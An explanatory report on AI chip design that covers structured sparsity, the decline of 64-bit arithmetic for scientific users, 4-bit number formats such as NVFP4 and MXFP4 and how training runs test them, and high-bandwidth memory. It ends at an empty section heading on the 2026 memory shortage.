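For example, with weights 0.8, −0.1, 0.05 and −0.6 and inputs 3, 5, 2 and 1, the full sum is 2.4 − 0.5 + 0.1 − 0.6 = 1.4. Pruning the two weights closest to zero leaves 2.4 − 0.6 = 1.8. The chip calculates the pruned sum exactly, but the network needs more training because pruning has changed it.

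Every group now needs the same amount of work, so the circuits stay synchronized. The pattern also saves memory, because two 8-bit weights and their labels take up 20 bits instead of the 32 needed for four weights. But a network in which 90% of the weights are zero still runs at most twice as fast, because the hardware skips only two of every four weights.

Nvidia researchers tested the method in *Accelerating Sparse Deep Neural Networks* (Mishra and colleagues, 2021). They trained a network normally, pruned it to the 2:4 pattern and repeated the training with the same settings. The pruned networks were about as accurate as the originals on a range of image and language tasks. However, repeating the training roughly doubles the computation it requires, and the benefit comes only when the finished model runs. The extra training is easier to justify for a small image classifier than for a language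 model that took months to train.

Doubling the arithmetic rate also doesn't double the speed of a whole program. If sparsity halved all the arithmetic time of the typical language model in *Defying Moore* and changed nothing else, the model would run 1.47 times as fast. If all the data fetched were also pruned 8-bit weights, the model would run about 1.7 times as fast.

### How often users get the higher rate

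There is little public data on how often customers use 2:4 sparsity, but Nvidia's specifications suggest that it is not normally used in training. Nvidia labels Rubin's 4-bit inference rate as sparse but all of the chip's training rates as dense.

Nvidia has since found a use for the pattern that doesn't require pruned weights. In a step called attention, language models score how relevant each token is to every other token. They then turn the scores into proportions and use them to combine information from the other tokens. According to Nvidia, Rubin can calculate all the scores, keep two in every four, and skip the rest both when it calculates the proportions and when it does the matrix multiplication that follows. Developers don't have to change the surrounding parts of the model.

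The saving is limited because the chip still has to calculate every score before it can discard any. Attention consists mainly of two matrix multiplications of about equal size, and only the second becomes sparse. Even if the second ran twice as fast, the two together would still take three quarters of the original time, a speedup of 1.33 times. Discarding scores is also an approximation. Nvidia calls it safe, but its accuracy on long texts would need independent testing.

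ServeTheHome reported from the 2026 Hot Chips conference that Nvidia presents Rubin's "adaptive sparsity" as useful for both training and inference. This is a claim about what the hardware can do, not a measurement of customer use. For now, it is safest to assume that users get the dense rate unless a test on their model shows otherwise.

The choice between the two rates changes the apparent progress from one generation to the next. The table gives peak rates in trillions of operations per second:

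| Chip | Number format | Dense | Sparse | Sparse ÷ dense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 8-bit | 624 | 1,248 | 2 |
| H100 | 8-bit | about 2,000 | 4,000 | 2 |
| B200 | 4-bit | about 10,000 | 20,000 | 2 |
| Rubin | 4-bit | 35,000 | 50,000 | 1.4 |

Dally's slides don't label the B200's 20,000 trillion operations per second as sparse, but doubling Epoch AI's 16-bit rate for 8-bit numbers and again for 4-bit numbers gives only 8,800 trillion, which implies that the slides' figure includes sparsity. The slides also list a rack of 72 Blackwell GPUs at 720,000 trillion operations per second for training, or 10,000 trillion per GPU. This is the slides' 8-bit rate for the B200, so by the same reasoning it also includes sparsity. A training run that can't use sparsity would get at most half that rate.

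SiliconANGLE (2026) almost certainly compared a sparse rate for Rubin with a dense rate for Blackwell when it listed them at 50,000 trillion and "up to" 10,000 trillion operations per second, a fivefold difference. Rubin is about 3.5 times as fast as the B200 comparing dense rates, and 2.5 times as fast comparing sparse rates. A buyer who can't use sparsity gets 70% of Rubin's headline rate, compared with about half of the B200's.

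### What scientific users lost

Simulations of weather, molecules or burning fuel often need 64-bit numbers, because small rounding errors can build up over billions of steps. These numbers need large circuits. By Dally's figures, a 32-bit floating-point multiplier takes up 4.7 times the area of a 16-bit one. If doubling the width again has the same effect, each 64-bit multiplier that Nvidia leaves out makes room for about 20 16-bit multipliers that AI customers can use.

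Hardwareluxx's *Rubin HPC* lists the 64-bit rates of recent accelerators. The table sets them beside each chip's dense 16-bit rate, again in trillions of operations per second:

| Chip | 64-bit, ordinary circuits | 16-bit, matrix units | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 9.7 | 312 | 32 |
| H100 | 34 | 990 | 29 |
| B200 | 37 | 2,200 | 59 |
| Rubin | 33 | 4,000 | 121 |

From the H100 to Rubin, the 16-bit rate rose fourfold while the 64-bit rate stayed almost the same. The B300, a later Blackwell chip, performs only 1.25 trillion 64-bit operations per second. The H100's matrix units worked directly on 64-bit numbers at 67 trillion operations per second, twice the rate of its ordinary circuits. On the B200, both rates are 37 trillion.

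As a substitute, Nvidia offers emulation software that splits each 64-bit number into several short integers, multiplies the pieces on the matrix units and combines the results. According to ServerNews' *FP64 у вас ненастоящий*, this lets Rubin perform up to 200 trillion 64-bit operations per second in matrix multiplication, three times the H100's rate. ServerNews' *NVIDIA ускорила эмуляцию FP64-вычислений на своих ИИ-чипах* reported that on the RTX PRO 6000, a Blackwell workstation and server card, a newer version of the method was 10 times as fast as the card's own 64-bit circuits for small matrices and 23 times as fast for large ones. The gain is so large partly because that card has very few 64-bit circuits.

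Dan Ernst, who runs Nvidia's supercomputing products, said that emulation is at least as accurate as 64-bit matrix hardware. Nicholas Malaya of AMD, Nvidia's main rival in GPUs, disagreed. According to ServerNews, he said that emulation works well when small changes in the input cause only small changes in the result, as in the Linpack test that ranks supercomputers, but can fail in simulations of materials or combustion, where small errors can grow. He also said that it needs about twice the memory and doesn't fully follow the standard rules for special values such as infinity. Both men work for companies with products to sell, and emulation's accuracy may vary between programs. Emulation speeds up only matrix multiplication, so other 64-bit calculations still run at Rubin's 33 trillion operations per second.

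Some laboratories have accepted this trade-off. NVIDIA (2026) announced in June that the Leibniz Supercomputing Centre in Germany and two American national laboratories would build supercomputers with Rubin. Others chose AMD's MI430X, which is planned to perform 288 trillion 64-bit operations per second without emulation, almost nine times Rubin's rate. Clubic's *Avec Rubin HPC, NVIDIA dévoile un monstre* (2026) lists Oak Ridge National Laboratory's Discovery and France's Alice Recoque among the machines that will use the MI430X.

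On 16 November 2026, Nvidia announced a separate chip for science, Rubin HPC, for release in 2028. *NVIDIA Announces Rubin HPC GPU At SC26*, an article on the Malaysian site Lowyat.NET, quotes Nvidia describing a "balanced design, scaling data movement and compute together rather than increasing compute alone". The chip will have more than 50,000 of Nvidia's general-purpose arithmetic units, compared with 28,672 on the ordinary Rubin, and what Nvidia calls "sparse data acceleration". Scientific data often lies scattered in memory, and the new circuits help deliver it to the arithmetic units in time, which is a different purpose from that of 2:4 sparsity.

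Nvidia has not said how fast the chip will be in 64-bit arithmetic. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia announces Rubin HPC GPU with 'record number of CUDA cores'* (2026) notes that Nvidia didn't say in the announcement whether it has given more of the chip to 64-bit circuits. According to Clubic, Ernst mentioned 64-bit matrix hardware for the company's scientific products when The Register asked him, but gave no figures.

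### How much depends on AI buyers

Nvidia and Google built their matrix units for neural networks, but H. T. Kung and Charles Leiserson had described the underlying idea, systolic arrays, in the late 1970s for general matrix calculations. Emulation now gives scientists a reason to want fast matrix units, and ServerNews reports that Rubin has a new 12-bit integer format that suits emulation well. Structured sparsity has no comparable market outside neural networks. The zeros in a scientific matrix reflect the physical problem, so they rarely fit the required pattern of two in every group of four, and they can't be moved by retraining as they can in a neural network.

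If AI companies stopped training frontier models but kept running the ones they had, they would still need matrix units. Sparsity might become more attractive, since owners would have more time to recover the cost of pruning and retraining a model that stays in service for years. Dally suggested going further and keeping only 25% or 10% of the weights, which would cut the multiplications to a half or a fifth of what 2:4 sparsity requires. Any speedup on a real model would depend on its accuracy after such heavy pruning and on whether designers can keep the pattern regular.

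If all AI chip purchases collapsed, work on structured sparsity would probably end. The collapse would do less harm to matrix units, because the existing designs would remain and removing the remaining instruction overhead would improve efficiency by only 11% or 12%.

Scientific users could gain or lose from such a collapse. Chip designers would have more reason to give space back to 64-bit circuits, and scientists would no longer have to compete with richer customers. ServerNews reports that some scientists fear AMD will neglect the MI430X because AI accelerators earn more. But science also uses equipment that AI customers help to pay for. Nvidia says its new rack of general-purpose processors for climate and molecular simulations reuses the chassis, power distribution and cooling of its AI racks. Without AI orders, scientific customers would have to pay more of the cost of developing such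 parts.

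## Lower-precision number formats and the training runs that test them

Dally attributes the largest factor in his list, 32, to shorter numbers. A chip can multiply them with smaller circuits and fetch more of them per byte, but they are less exact. The effect of the lost precision on inference is easy to check, because engineers can round a finished model's weights and see whether its answers get worse. The effect on training is harder to judge, because rounding errors enter hundreds of thousands of successive updates and the harm may not appear until late in the run.

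### How a chip stores a fraction

Computers store fractions in a binary form of scientific notation. One bit holds the sign, several hold the exponent (a power of two), and the rest hold the mantissa, the part after a leading 1:

value = ± (1 + mantissa) × 2^(exponent − offset)

The offset is a constant subtracted from the stored exponent to allow negative powers. Engineers call the 4-bit format on Nvidia's Blackwell chips E2M1, for its two exponent bits and one mantissa bit. Its offset is 1, so a sign bit of 0, exponent bits of 11 and a mantissa bit of 1 stand for (1 + 0.5) × 2^(3 − 1) = 6. The format can represent only 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6, and their negatives.

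Extra exponent bits widen the range of sizes, while extra mantissa bits narrow the gaps between neighbouring values:

| Format | Exponent bits | Mantissa bits | Largest value | One-bit products per multiplication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 8 | 23 | 3 × 10³⁸ | 576 |
| FP16 | 5 | 10 | 65,504 | 121 |
| BF16 | 8 | 7 | 3 × 10³⁸ | 64 |
| FP8 (E4M3) | 4 | 3 | 448 | 16 |
| FP4 (E2M1) | 2 | 1 | 6 | 4 |

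To multiply two floating-point numbers, a chip adds their exponents and multiplies their mantissas. As in long multiplication, it multiplies each bit of one mantissa by each bit of the other, so the work grows with the square of the mantissa's length. The work of moving a number grows only in proportion to the number's length. Counting the leading 1, FP32 needs 24 × 24 = 576 one-bit products and FP16 needs 11 × 11 = 121. That ratio of 4.8 is close to the 4.7-fold difference in multiplier area that Dally gives.

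Multiplying two FP4 numbers takes one-sixteenth as many one-bit products as multiplying two BF16 numbers, but the matrix units still add the results in higher precision, and the circuitry for that doesn't shrink in proportion. According to Nvidia's *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025), 4-bit matrix multiplication runs four times as fast as 16-bit on a GB200 and six times as fast on a GB300, a later Blackwell chip.

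### From 32 bits to 8

Low-precision training can lose updates to a model's weights because each update is usually far smaller than the weight it changes. Near 1, neighbouring FP16 values are about 0.001 apart, so adding 0.0001 to a weight of 1 changes nothing, even if the software does it 10,000 times.

Micikevicius and colleagues avoided this in *Mixed Precision Training* (2017) by multiplying in FP16 while keeping a master copy of the weights in FP32. They also had to protect the gradients, which determine how much each weight changes, because FP16 rounded many small ones to zero. They multiplied the training error by a large constant to make the gradients big enough to store, then divided the gradients by the same constant before updating the weights. BF16 makes this scaling largely unnecessary because it has the same exponent range as FP32.

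The problem of range came back with FP8. The Chinese company DeepSeek dealt with it in DeepSeek-V3 (2024), a model with 671 billion weights, by giving each small group of numbers its own scale. DeepSeek trained the model on 14.8 trillion tokens and did most of the matrix multiplication in FP8. It had first tried the method on two smaller models, each trained on about a trillion tokens. Their loss, a measure of prediction error, stayed within 0.25% of the loss in BF16.

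### One scale for 16 numbers

A 4-bit format can represent only eight magnitudes, so it depends on good scaling. Software divides a block of numbers by a shared scale, rounds each result to the nearest available value and stores the scale with the block. MXFP4, an industry standard published by the Open Compute Project, uses blocks of 32 numbers and scales that must be powers of two. Nvidia's NVFP4 uses blocks of 16 and stores each scale as an FP8 number, which allows more finely spaced scales. It also adds one 32-bit scale for the whole table of numbers to keep the block scales within FP8's range.

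A block of four numbers is enough to show the difference. Take 0.84, −0.50, 0.20 and 0.03:

1. The largest number should land on 6, so the ideal scale is 0.84 ÷ 6 = 0.14.
2. Dividing by 0.14 gives 6, −3.57, 1.43 and 0.21.
3. The nearest available values are 6, −4, 1.5 and 0.
4. Multiplying by 0.14 again gives 0.84, −0.56, 0.21 and 0.

FP8 includes 0.140625, so NVFP4 can come within 0.5% of the ideal scale. MXFP4 has to use 0.125 or 0.25. The smaller scale would push 0.84 beyond the limit of 6, so suppose the software rounds up:

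| Original | NVFP4 | Error | MXFP4 | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.84 | 0.84 | 0 | 0.75 | −0.09 |
| −0.50 | −0.56 | −0.06 | −0.50 | 0 |
| 0.20 | 0.21 | +0.01 | 0.25 | +0.05 |
| 0.03 | 0 | −0.03 | 0 | −0.03 |

The sum of the squared errors is 2.5 times as large with MXFP4, which here leaves the values 4 and 6 unused. NVFP4 is more accurate but needs more storage, about 4.5 bits per number including the scales, compared with 4.25 for MXFP4 (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026, *Pushing Intelligence to 4-bit*). It therefore reduces memory traffic by a factor of about 3.6 compared with 16-bit numbers, not 4. The extra energy can be very small. On a test chip in Dally's slides, separate scales for short groups of 4-bit integers increased energy use by 0.8%.

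One unusually large number can reduce the precision of the others in its block. If the first number were 8.4 instead of 0.84, the scale would be 1.4 and the other three would become −0.7, 0 and 0. With smaller blocks, each outlier affects fewer numbers. In the *NUS120 Distinguished Speaker Series*, Dally described another remedy, which is to cap the outliers so that the remaining numbers get finer steps. He said the best cap is the one at which the error from capping equals the error from rounding, and that four bits then work almost as well as six. Nvidia's training recipe uses the more cautious method of scaling each block so that its largest number becomes 6, as in the example.

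### How Nvidia trains in 4 bits

Most of the work in training happens in linear layers, which multiply their input by a matrix of weights. Each layer needs three matrix multiplications per step: one for its outputs, one to pass gradients back to the layer before it, and one to find the gradients of its own weights. Nvidia's recipe rounds the inputs of all three to NVFP4. It keeps the master weights in FP32 and leaves attention and several other steps in higher precision. Four measures limit the damage from rounding:

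- About 15% of the linear layers, mostly near the end of the network, stay in BF16. When Nvidia put every linear layer in 4 bits, training diverged, which means that the loss rose instead of continuing to fall.
- Software spreads out outliers by replacing each group of numbers with scaled sums and differences, an operation called a Hadamard transform. For example, 8, 0, 0 and 0 become 4, 4, 4 and 4, which fit a shared scale better. Transforming both inputs in the same way leaves their product unchanged, apart from rounding.
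- Gradients use random rounding. A value of 2.2 becomes 2 with a probability of 80% and 3 with a probability of 20%, so the average is still 2.2. Ordinary rounding would always give 2, and the errors would build up in one direction.
- Weights share scales in square blocks of 16 by 16. The backward calculation reads the weights by column instead of by row, and a square block gives each weight the same rounded value both ways.

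Nvidia used this recipe to train a model with 12 billion weights on 10 trillion tokens and compared it with an FP8 version. The 4-bit model's loss stayed within 1% of the FP8 model's for most of the run. The gap grew to slightly more than 1.5% in the last phase, when the software makes progressively smaller updates to the weights. On MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, the 4-bit model scored 62.58% and the FP8 model 62.62%. The 4-bit model was slightly better at mathematics but worse at coding, where it scored 56.7% against the FP8 model's 59.5%. Nvidia suspects the coding difference is noise. Switching to BF16 for the last phase reduces the loss gap.

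The choice of scale mattered a lot. In a separate test, which trained a model with 8 billion weights on a trillion tokens, the final loss was about 1.5% above BF16's with NVFP4 and 2.5% above it with MXFP4. MXFP4 needed 36% more tokens to match NVFP4's loss.

That result implies that closing a loss gap takes roughly 36% more tokens for each percentage point. Closing a gap of 1.5% would then take nearly 60% more tokens, and closing a gap of 0.4% about 13% more. A faster format saves no time if the model needs proportionally more training. However, these figures extrapolate from a single comparison, and the 12-billion-parameter model's test scores suggest that a small loss gap does less practical harm than they imply.

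The time saved is also smaller than the peak rates suggest. NVFP4's peak rate is twice that of FP8 on the GB200 and three times on the GB300. But when NVIDIA measured training speed on two of Meta's open models, Llama 3 8B and Llama 3.1 405B, NVFP4 was only 1.31 to 1.73 times as fast as FP8. The larger model trained 1.44 times as fast on the GB200 and 1.73 times as fast on the GB300, which is roughly what we would expect if the multiplications moved to 4 bits had taken about three fifths of the running time in FP8. Smaller models may gain less. *Dory1.0-4B* (2026) reports that a model with 4 billion weights trained only about 20% faster in NVFP4 than in BF16.

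### Why short tests can mislead

If only a training run at the scale of the largest models can prove that a new format works, progress in formats depends on companies that pay for such runs. There is good evidence that small tests miss important effects. *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?* (Agrusa, Panferov and colleagues, 2026) compared several 4-bit recipes on models with 8 billion and about 30 billion weights. The ranking of the recipes kept changing until well past 150 billion tokens, and weaker recipes often looked better at first. The best recipe diverged on the 8-billion-weight model after more than 300 billion tokens when all the linear layers were in 4 bits, although a close variant had worked on small models in short runs.

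The value of random rounding also depends on scale. *Dissecting Outlier Dynamics in LLM NVFP4 Pretraining* (2026) reports that removing it when training a model with 1.3 billion weights on 60 billion tokens raised the loss gap to BF16 only from 0.59% to 0.66%. But Nvidia found it essential for its model with 12 billion weights. Similarly, randomly flipping the signs of numbers before the Hadamard transform made no difference in Nvidia's small models but helped in larger ones trained for longer. Nvidia believes larger models have more outliers.

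Failures late in a training run are the hardest to predict. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes the training of an Nvidia model that uses 55 billion of its 550 billion weights for each token. Nvidia trained the model in NVFP4 on 20 trillion tokens and said in June 2026 that this was, to its knowledge, the largest stable and accurate NVFP4 run. Larger open models have come out since, such as Meta's Muse Spark Open, which Nvidia lists at 816 billion weights, but a model's size doesn't reveal which format its developer trained it in.

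Training of Nemotron 3 Ultra diverged twice. Nvidia traced the divergence at about 8 trillion tokens to a shortcut outside the 4-bit calculations: engineers had switched the running totals of some gradients from FP32 to BF16 to save time. Near 1, BF16 values are about 0.008 apart, so adding anything smaller than about 0.004 has no effect. The model was also learning to predict tokens further ahead, but training gave those predictions so little weight that their gradients were essentially lost in the BF16 totals. Nvidia went back to an earlier checkpoint (a saved copy of the model) and restored FP32 for the totals, and training became stable again. A test of one or two trillion tokens would probably have missed the fault.

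Nvidia never found the cause of the other divergence, which occurred at about 16 trillion tokens. Switching a copy of the model to BF16 didn't stop it, so 4-bit arithmetic was not the immediate cause, but the earlier 4-bit training might have left the model fragile. Nvidia resumed training from about 15 trillion tokens, began the final phase early and ended the run at 20 trillion.

### Why a frontier-scale run may not be necessary

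Researchers try to predict the effects of precision from small runs by fitting scaling laws, formulas that relate loss to a model's size and the amount of training data. Kumar and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Precision*, fitted such a formula to more than 465 training runs. In their account, a model with imprecise weights behaves like a smaller model:

effective number of weights = actual number × (1 − e^(−bits ÷ γ))

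Here γ is a constant that the researchers estimate from the runs. Activations, the values that pass between layers, add a similar factor. With an illustrative γ of 2, going from 8 bits to 4 shrinks the effective model by 12%, and going from 4 to 2 shrinks it by another 27%. If each halving of precision doubles the speed, a developer can work out when the extra speed no longer makes up for the smaller effective model. Kumar and colleagues put the best training precision at about 7 or 8 bits.

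Their largest models had 1.7 billion weights and were trained on 26 billion tokens, well short of the 150 billion at which Agrusa and colleagues' rankings began to settle. NVFP4 also didn't exist yet, so the fits don't include its fine-grained scales. Agrusa and colleagues describe a later method, Quartet, in which rounding in the forward calculation acts like having fewer weights, while biased gradients act like having less training data. That helps explain why random rounding matters more for gradients than for weights. However, a smooth formula for loss can't predict that a training run will suddenly diverge.

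Medium-sized runs can catch some divergences at a fraction of the cost. Training takes about six operations per weight per token, two for each of the three matrix multiplications. The next table applies this rule to the 4-bit runs, counting only the weights used for each token. It converts the result to GPU-hours at 2,000 trillion operations per second, about the rate that NVIDIA measured for Llama 3 8B on the GB200:

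| 4-bit run | Tokens | Operations | GPU-hours | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion weights, all linear layers in 4 bits | 0.3 trillion | 1.4 × 10²² | 2,000 | Diverged soon after |
| About 30 billion weights, 3.2 billion per token | 1 trillion | 1.9 × 10²² | 2,700 | Loss within 0.81% of BF16 |
| 8 billion weights, some layers in BF16 | 1 trillion | 4.8 × 10²² | 6,700 | Loss within 1.2% of BF16 |
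| 12 billion weights | 10 trillion | 7.2 × 10²³ | 100,000 | Final loss about 1.5% above FP8 |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra, 55 billion per token | 20 trillion | 6.6 × 10²⁴ | 900,000 | Loss within 0.4% of BF16 in short comparisons |

These times are rough estimates, particularly for Nemotron 3 Ultra, which probably ran less efficiently because its work was spread over many chips and many small groups of weights. The failure with all layers in 4 bits appeared after about 1/450 as much computation as Nemotron 3 Ultra used, or two hours on a thousand GPUs. By Nvidia's 2025 estimate, a leading model takes tens to hundreds of yottaflops (10²⁵ to 10²⁶ operations or more), which is more than Nemotron 3 Ultra used.

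Developers can also limit the damage from a mistake by leaving sensitive layers in BF16, switching formats near the end of training, or returning to a checkpoint, as Nvidia did. They can measure the effect of 4-bit training without a second full-length run as a baseline. At three points in the training of Nemotron 3 Ultra, Nvidia copied the model and trained the copy in BF16 for 74 billion tokens, less than 0.4% of the full run each time. The loss gap between the 4-bit run and the BF16 copies averaged below 0.4%, smaller than in Nvidia's smaller models. This probably understates the harm from 4-bit training, because each copy inherited the effects of all the earlier 4-bit steps. In two of the three comparisons, the gap was still growing when the test ended.

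How much protection a model needs also depends on its design. *Dory1.0-4B* used NVFP4 for about 4.5 trillion tokens without exempting the first or last layers, although Agrusa and colleagues found that kind of exemption necessary. The model is smaller and has an unusual design that keeps its internal values normalised, which may prevent some outliers.

A new training format seems to need a series of tests more than a single frontier-scale run. Short runs reveal gross failures, runs of about a trillion tokens can rank the recipes, and longer runs reveal faults such as the lost gradients in Nemotron 3 Ultra. If companies stopped training frontier models, a chip designer could still afford most of these tests but would have less reason to run them, because the customers who train the most save the most from a faster training format.

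### Testing a format on a finished model

Inference needs no such series, because engineers can round a copy of a finished model, test it, and try another scale if the result is poor. NVIDIA describes several ways to choose the scales and says finding the best 4-bit version takes some iterations.

NVFP4 versions of models mostly score about as well as the higher-precision versions. Huang and colleagues report that rounding DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, from FP8 to NVFP4 lowered its MMLU-Pro score from 85 to 84 and raised its score on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition from 89 to 91. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) compares BF16 and NVFP4 versions of another Nvidia model. Of 13 scores, seven fell, four rose and two stayed the same, and the average fell by 0.15 points. The largest drop was on Terminal-Bench, a test of work at a computer's command line, from 24.4% to 22.1%. An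 average can hide such losses, so buyers have reason to test the tasks that matter to them.

Some developers use quantization-aware training, which rounds the weights to a lower-precision format during training so that the model learns to work with the rounded values. OpenAI did this with MXFP4 for the expert layers of its gpt-oss models, which hold more than 90% of the weights. At 4.25 bits each, 120 billion weights take up about 64 gigabytes, compared with 240 gigabytes in BF16, so they fit on one 80-gigabyte GPU.

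DeepSeek-V4, which has 1.6 trillion weights and is larger than Nemotron 3 Ultra, also has 4-bit expert weights. This doesn't show that all three multiplications of the training step work in 4 bits. Huang and colleagues write that DeepSeek-V4 uses NVFP4's 16-number blocks, but FriendliAI (2026), which hosts a converted version of the smaller DeepSeek-V4-Flash, describes that model's original expert weights as MXFP4 with blocks of 32. The conversion to NVFP4 left every weight unchanged, because an FP8 scale can also represent powers of two.

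Inference customers would still benefit from 4-bit hardware if frontier training stopped. Smaller weights help them even when memory rather than arithmetic limits speed, and they face little of the risk that makes training formats hard to validate.

### The room below 4 bits

Dally said chips "can go quite a bit less than four bits" and expects several more doublings, though he expects them to be harder than the step from FP32 to FP16. In his 2024 slides, he projects a further tenfold gain in efficiency from better sparsity, number formats and data movement combined, so formats alone would contribute less than tenfold.

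The shared scales limit the saving. With an 8-bit scale for every 16 numbers, 2-bit numbers would take up 2.5 bits each, so memory traffic would fall by a factor of 1.8 compared with NVFP4. With 1-bit numbers and the same scale, it would fall by a factor of 3. Longer blocks would reduce this overhead, but each outlier would then make more numbers less precise. In principle the average can go below 1 bit, as Dally pointed out, by giving common values shorter codes. For instance, if 90% of the weights were zero, recording which ones are zero would take slightly less than half a bit per weight. This saves memory, but the chip has to decode the numbers before it can multiply them.

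A 2-bit format would speed up training only a little, even if it worked. In the Llama 3.1 405B measurements on the GB300, the 4-bit multiplications take up slightly more than a third of the remaining time, so doubling their speed would make the whole run about 1.2 times as fast. Since 4-bit training already relies on keeping some layers in BF16, the loss in accuracy could easily outweigh that gain.

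Dally also argued for logarithmic numbers, which store only a sign and an exponent but allow fractional exponents, as in 2^(1/4). Each value is the same percentage larger than the one before it. In his example, the largest rounding error is 9%, compared with 13% for a floating-point format. An extra mantissa bit roughly halves the error, so the gain is worth about half a bit.

Multiplying logarithmic numbers only requires adding their exponents. Adding logarithmic numbers is harder, because the chip must first convert them to ordinary numbers. Dally's solution is to sort the products by the fractional part of their exponents, keep a separate running total for each fraction and convert only those few totals at the end. Over tens of thousands of additions, the work of converting the totals becomes negligible. The energy saving would be greatest for longer numbers. An E2M1 multiplication already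 needs only four one-bit products, so a logarithmic format would save little.

Data that a model uses only briefly may be easier to store in fewer bits. One example is the key-value cache, the record of a conversation that a language model rereads for each new token. Huang and colleagues cite KVQuant, which stores this cache in about 3 bits per number with little loss of accuracy, and Quant VideoGen, which uses 2 bits for video models. These methods save memory but not necessarily arithmetic, because Blackwell chips have no built-in way to convert 2-bit integers and must do it in software.

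## High-bandwidth memory and who buys it

Storing numbers in fewer bits lets a chip do more calculations with each byte it fetches. AI accelerators rely on stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) beside the processor to fetch more bytes per second.

### How HBM works

Computers keep the data they are working on in DRAM, which stores each bit as an electric charge in a tiny cell. In a PC, the DRAM sits on separate modules, and relatively few wires connect it to the processor. HBM uses the same kind of cell, but the manufacturer assembles the dies differently:

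1. While the memory dies are still part of a thick silicon wafer, it etches holes partway through them and fills the holes with metal. Engineers call these vertical connections through-silicon vias.
2. It grinds the back of the wafer until the dies are very thin, about 30 micrometres in SK hynix's HBM3, which exposes the ends of the metal.
3. It stacks between 4 and 16 dies and joins them with microscopic bumps of solder.
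4. It puts the stack on a base die, which passes data between the memory layers and the processor.

The stack then goes within millimetres of the processor, which leaves room for far more wires than a circuit board could carry. The wires determine the bandwidth:

bandwidth in gigabytes per second = data pins × gigabits per second per pin ÷ 8

HBM4, the newest standard, has 2,048 pins per stack, each running at 8 gigabits per second. Dividing by 8 to convert bits to bytes gives 2,048 × 8 ÷ 8 = 2,048 gigabytes per second, or about 2 terabytes per second (TB/s), for each stack. SK hynix (2026) announced in June that it had shipped samples of the next version, HBM4E, which runs at up to 16 gigabits per second per pin. If HBM4E keeps the 2,048 pins, each stack can deliver up to 2,048 × 16 ÷ 8 = 4,096 gigabytes per second.

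| Version | Date | Pins | Gb/s per pin | GB/s per stack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HBM | October 2013 | 1,024 | 1 | 128 |
| HBM2 | January 2016 | 1,024 | 2 | 256 |
| HBM3 | January 2022 | 1,024 | 6.4 | 819 |
| HBM4 | April 2025 | 2,048 | 8 | 2,048 |
| HBM4E samples | June 2026 | 2,048 (assumed) | up to 16 | up to 4,096 |

The memory chips on an ordinary graphics card have 32 data pins each. To match the bandwidth of the first HBM stack, which ran each pin at 1 gigabit per second, such a chip would have to run each pin at 32 gigabits per second. Slow signals on many short wires also use less energy per bit than fast signals on a few long ones.

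### From graphics cards to AI accelerators

AMD began developing HBM in 2008 because graphics memory was using more and more power and space. SK hynix made the first HBM chip in 2013, and AMD brought it to market in its Fiji graphics cards in 2015. NEC and Fujitsu later put HBM in processors for scientific computing.

In an announcement reposted by TechPowerUp, JEDEC, the industry body that sets memory standards, listed graphics first among the uses of HBM2, followed by high-performance computing, servers, networking and client devices. In its HBM4 announcement on Business Wire, it listed generative AI first and high-end graphics cards third. According to James (2025), AMD, Nvidia and Google contributed to the HBM4 standard.

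AI probably accounts for more than 90% of HBM purchases, but the share is uncertain because published figures usually divide sales by supplier, not by use. Gaming cards have gone back to cheaper graphics memory, and there are few scientific supercomputers. NVIDIA says a 100-megawatt AI data centre holds 40,000 Rubin GPUs, about as many GPUs as Frontier, one of the largest scientific supercomputers. A laboratory replaces a machine like Frontier only about every five years.

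Scientists do benefit from faster memory, though. NVIDIA projects that a system of four Rubin GPUs will run simulations of fluids and underground rock three to four times as fast as four of its Grace Hopper chips, which use the H100's processor design. Rubin's 64-bit arithmetic is no faster than the H100's, so much of the gain probably comes from memory bandwidth. Rubin's 32-bit arithmetic, which is about twice as fast, and its much higher power limit also contribute.

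### What comes after HBM4

The HBM4 standard allows up to 16 layers of 4 gigabytes each, or 64 gigabytes per stack. Wang (2026), in *Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron face HBM4 race*, expected the market to move from HBM3E to HBM4 in the second half of 2026.

HBM4E doubles the standard's data rate per pin. SK hynix's samples hold 48 gigabytes in 12 layers and are over 20% more power-efficient than earlier models. If that means 20% more bits per unit of energy, a stack that moves data twice as fast would still use about 1.7 times as much power. This would make the stack harder to cool. SK hynix says it has reduced the stack's resistance to heat flow by 17%.

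HBM4E also lets customers adapt the base die to their own processors. Nvidia has designed one, called NVHBM, for companies that build chips to work with its links. The circuit that controls the memory normally sits on the processor, but Nvidia moves it to the base die. Nvidia says this frees enough space for up to 30% more computing circuits on the processor (Tom's Hardware, *Nvidia custom 'NVHBM' promises 30% higher bandwidth, 15% lower power*). The first partner is Annapurna Labs, which designs Amazon's AI chips.

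Later generations may use more layers. Blocks & Files' *High-bandwidth memory v4 supply takes shape* mentions 20 layers for HBM5 and 24 for HBM6. Extra layers add capacity but not bandwidth, because all the layers share the pins on the base die. Each extra layer also adds another chance of a defect that ruins the whole stack. If attaching each layer succeeded 99% of the time, 89% of 12-layer stacks would work, but only 79% of 24-layer stacks.

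SPHBM4, a new version of HBM, could reach buyers who can't afford the packaging that standard HBM needs. JEDEC describes it as HBM4's memory dies on a different base die, which manufacturers can mount on an ordinary chip substrate. It has 512 pins instead of HBM4's 2,048, so each pin must run at 32 gigabits per second to match HBM4's bandwidth of 2 terabytes per second.

These steps differ in how much they depend on AI customers:

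| Step | Main benefit | Likely buyers outside AI |
|---|---|---|
| HBM4 | Twice as many pins | Supercomputers |
| HBM4E | Up to twice the rate per pin | Supercomputers, in small numbers |
| Custom base dies | More room on the processor | None so far |
| 20 or 24 layers | Capacity | Few, though servers also use stacked DRAM |
| SPHBM4 | Cheaper packaging | Possibly servers and network equipment |

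Supercomputers mostly use accelerators that Nvidia and AMD also sell to AI companies. Supercomputers would benefit from HBM4E, but orders from supercomputing centers alone might not justify developing it.

### The shortage of 2026

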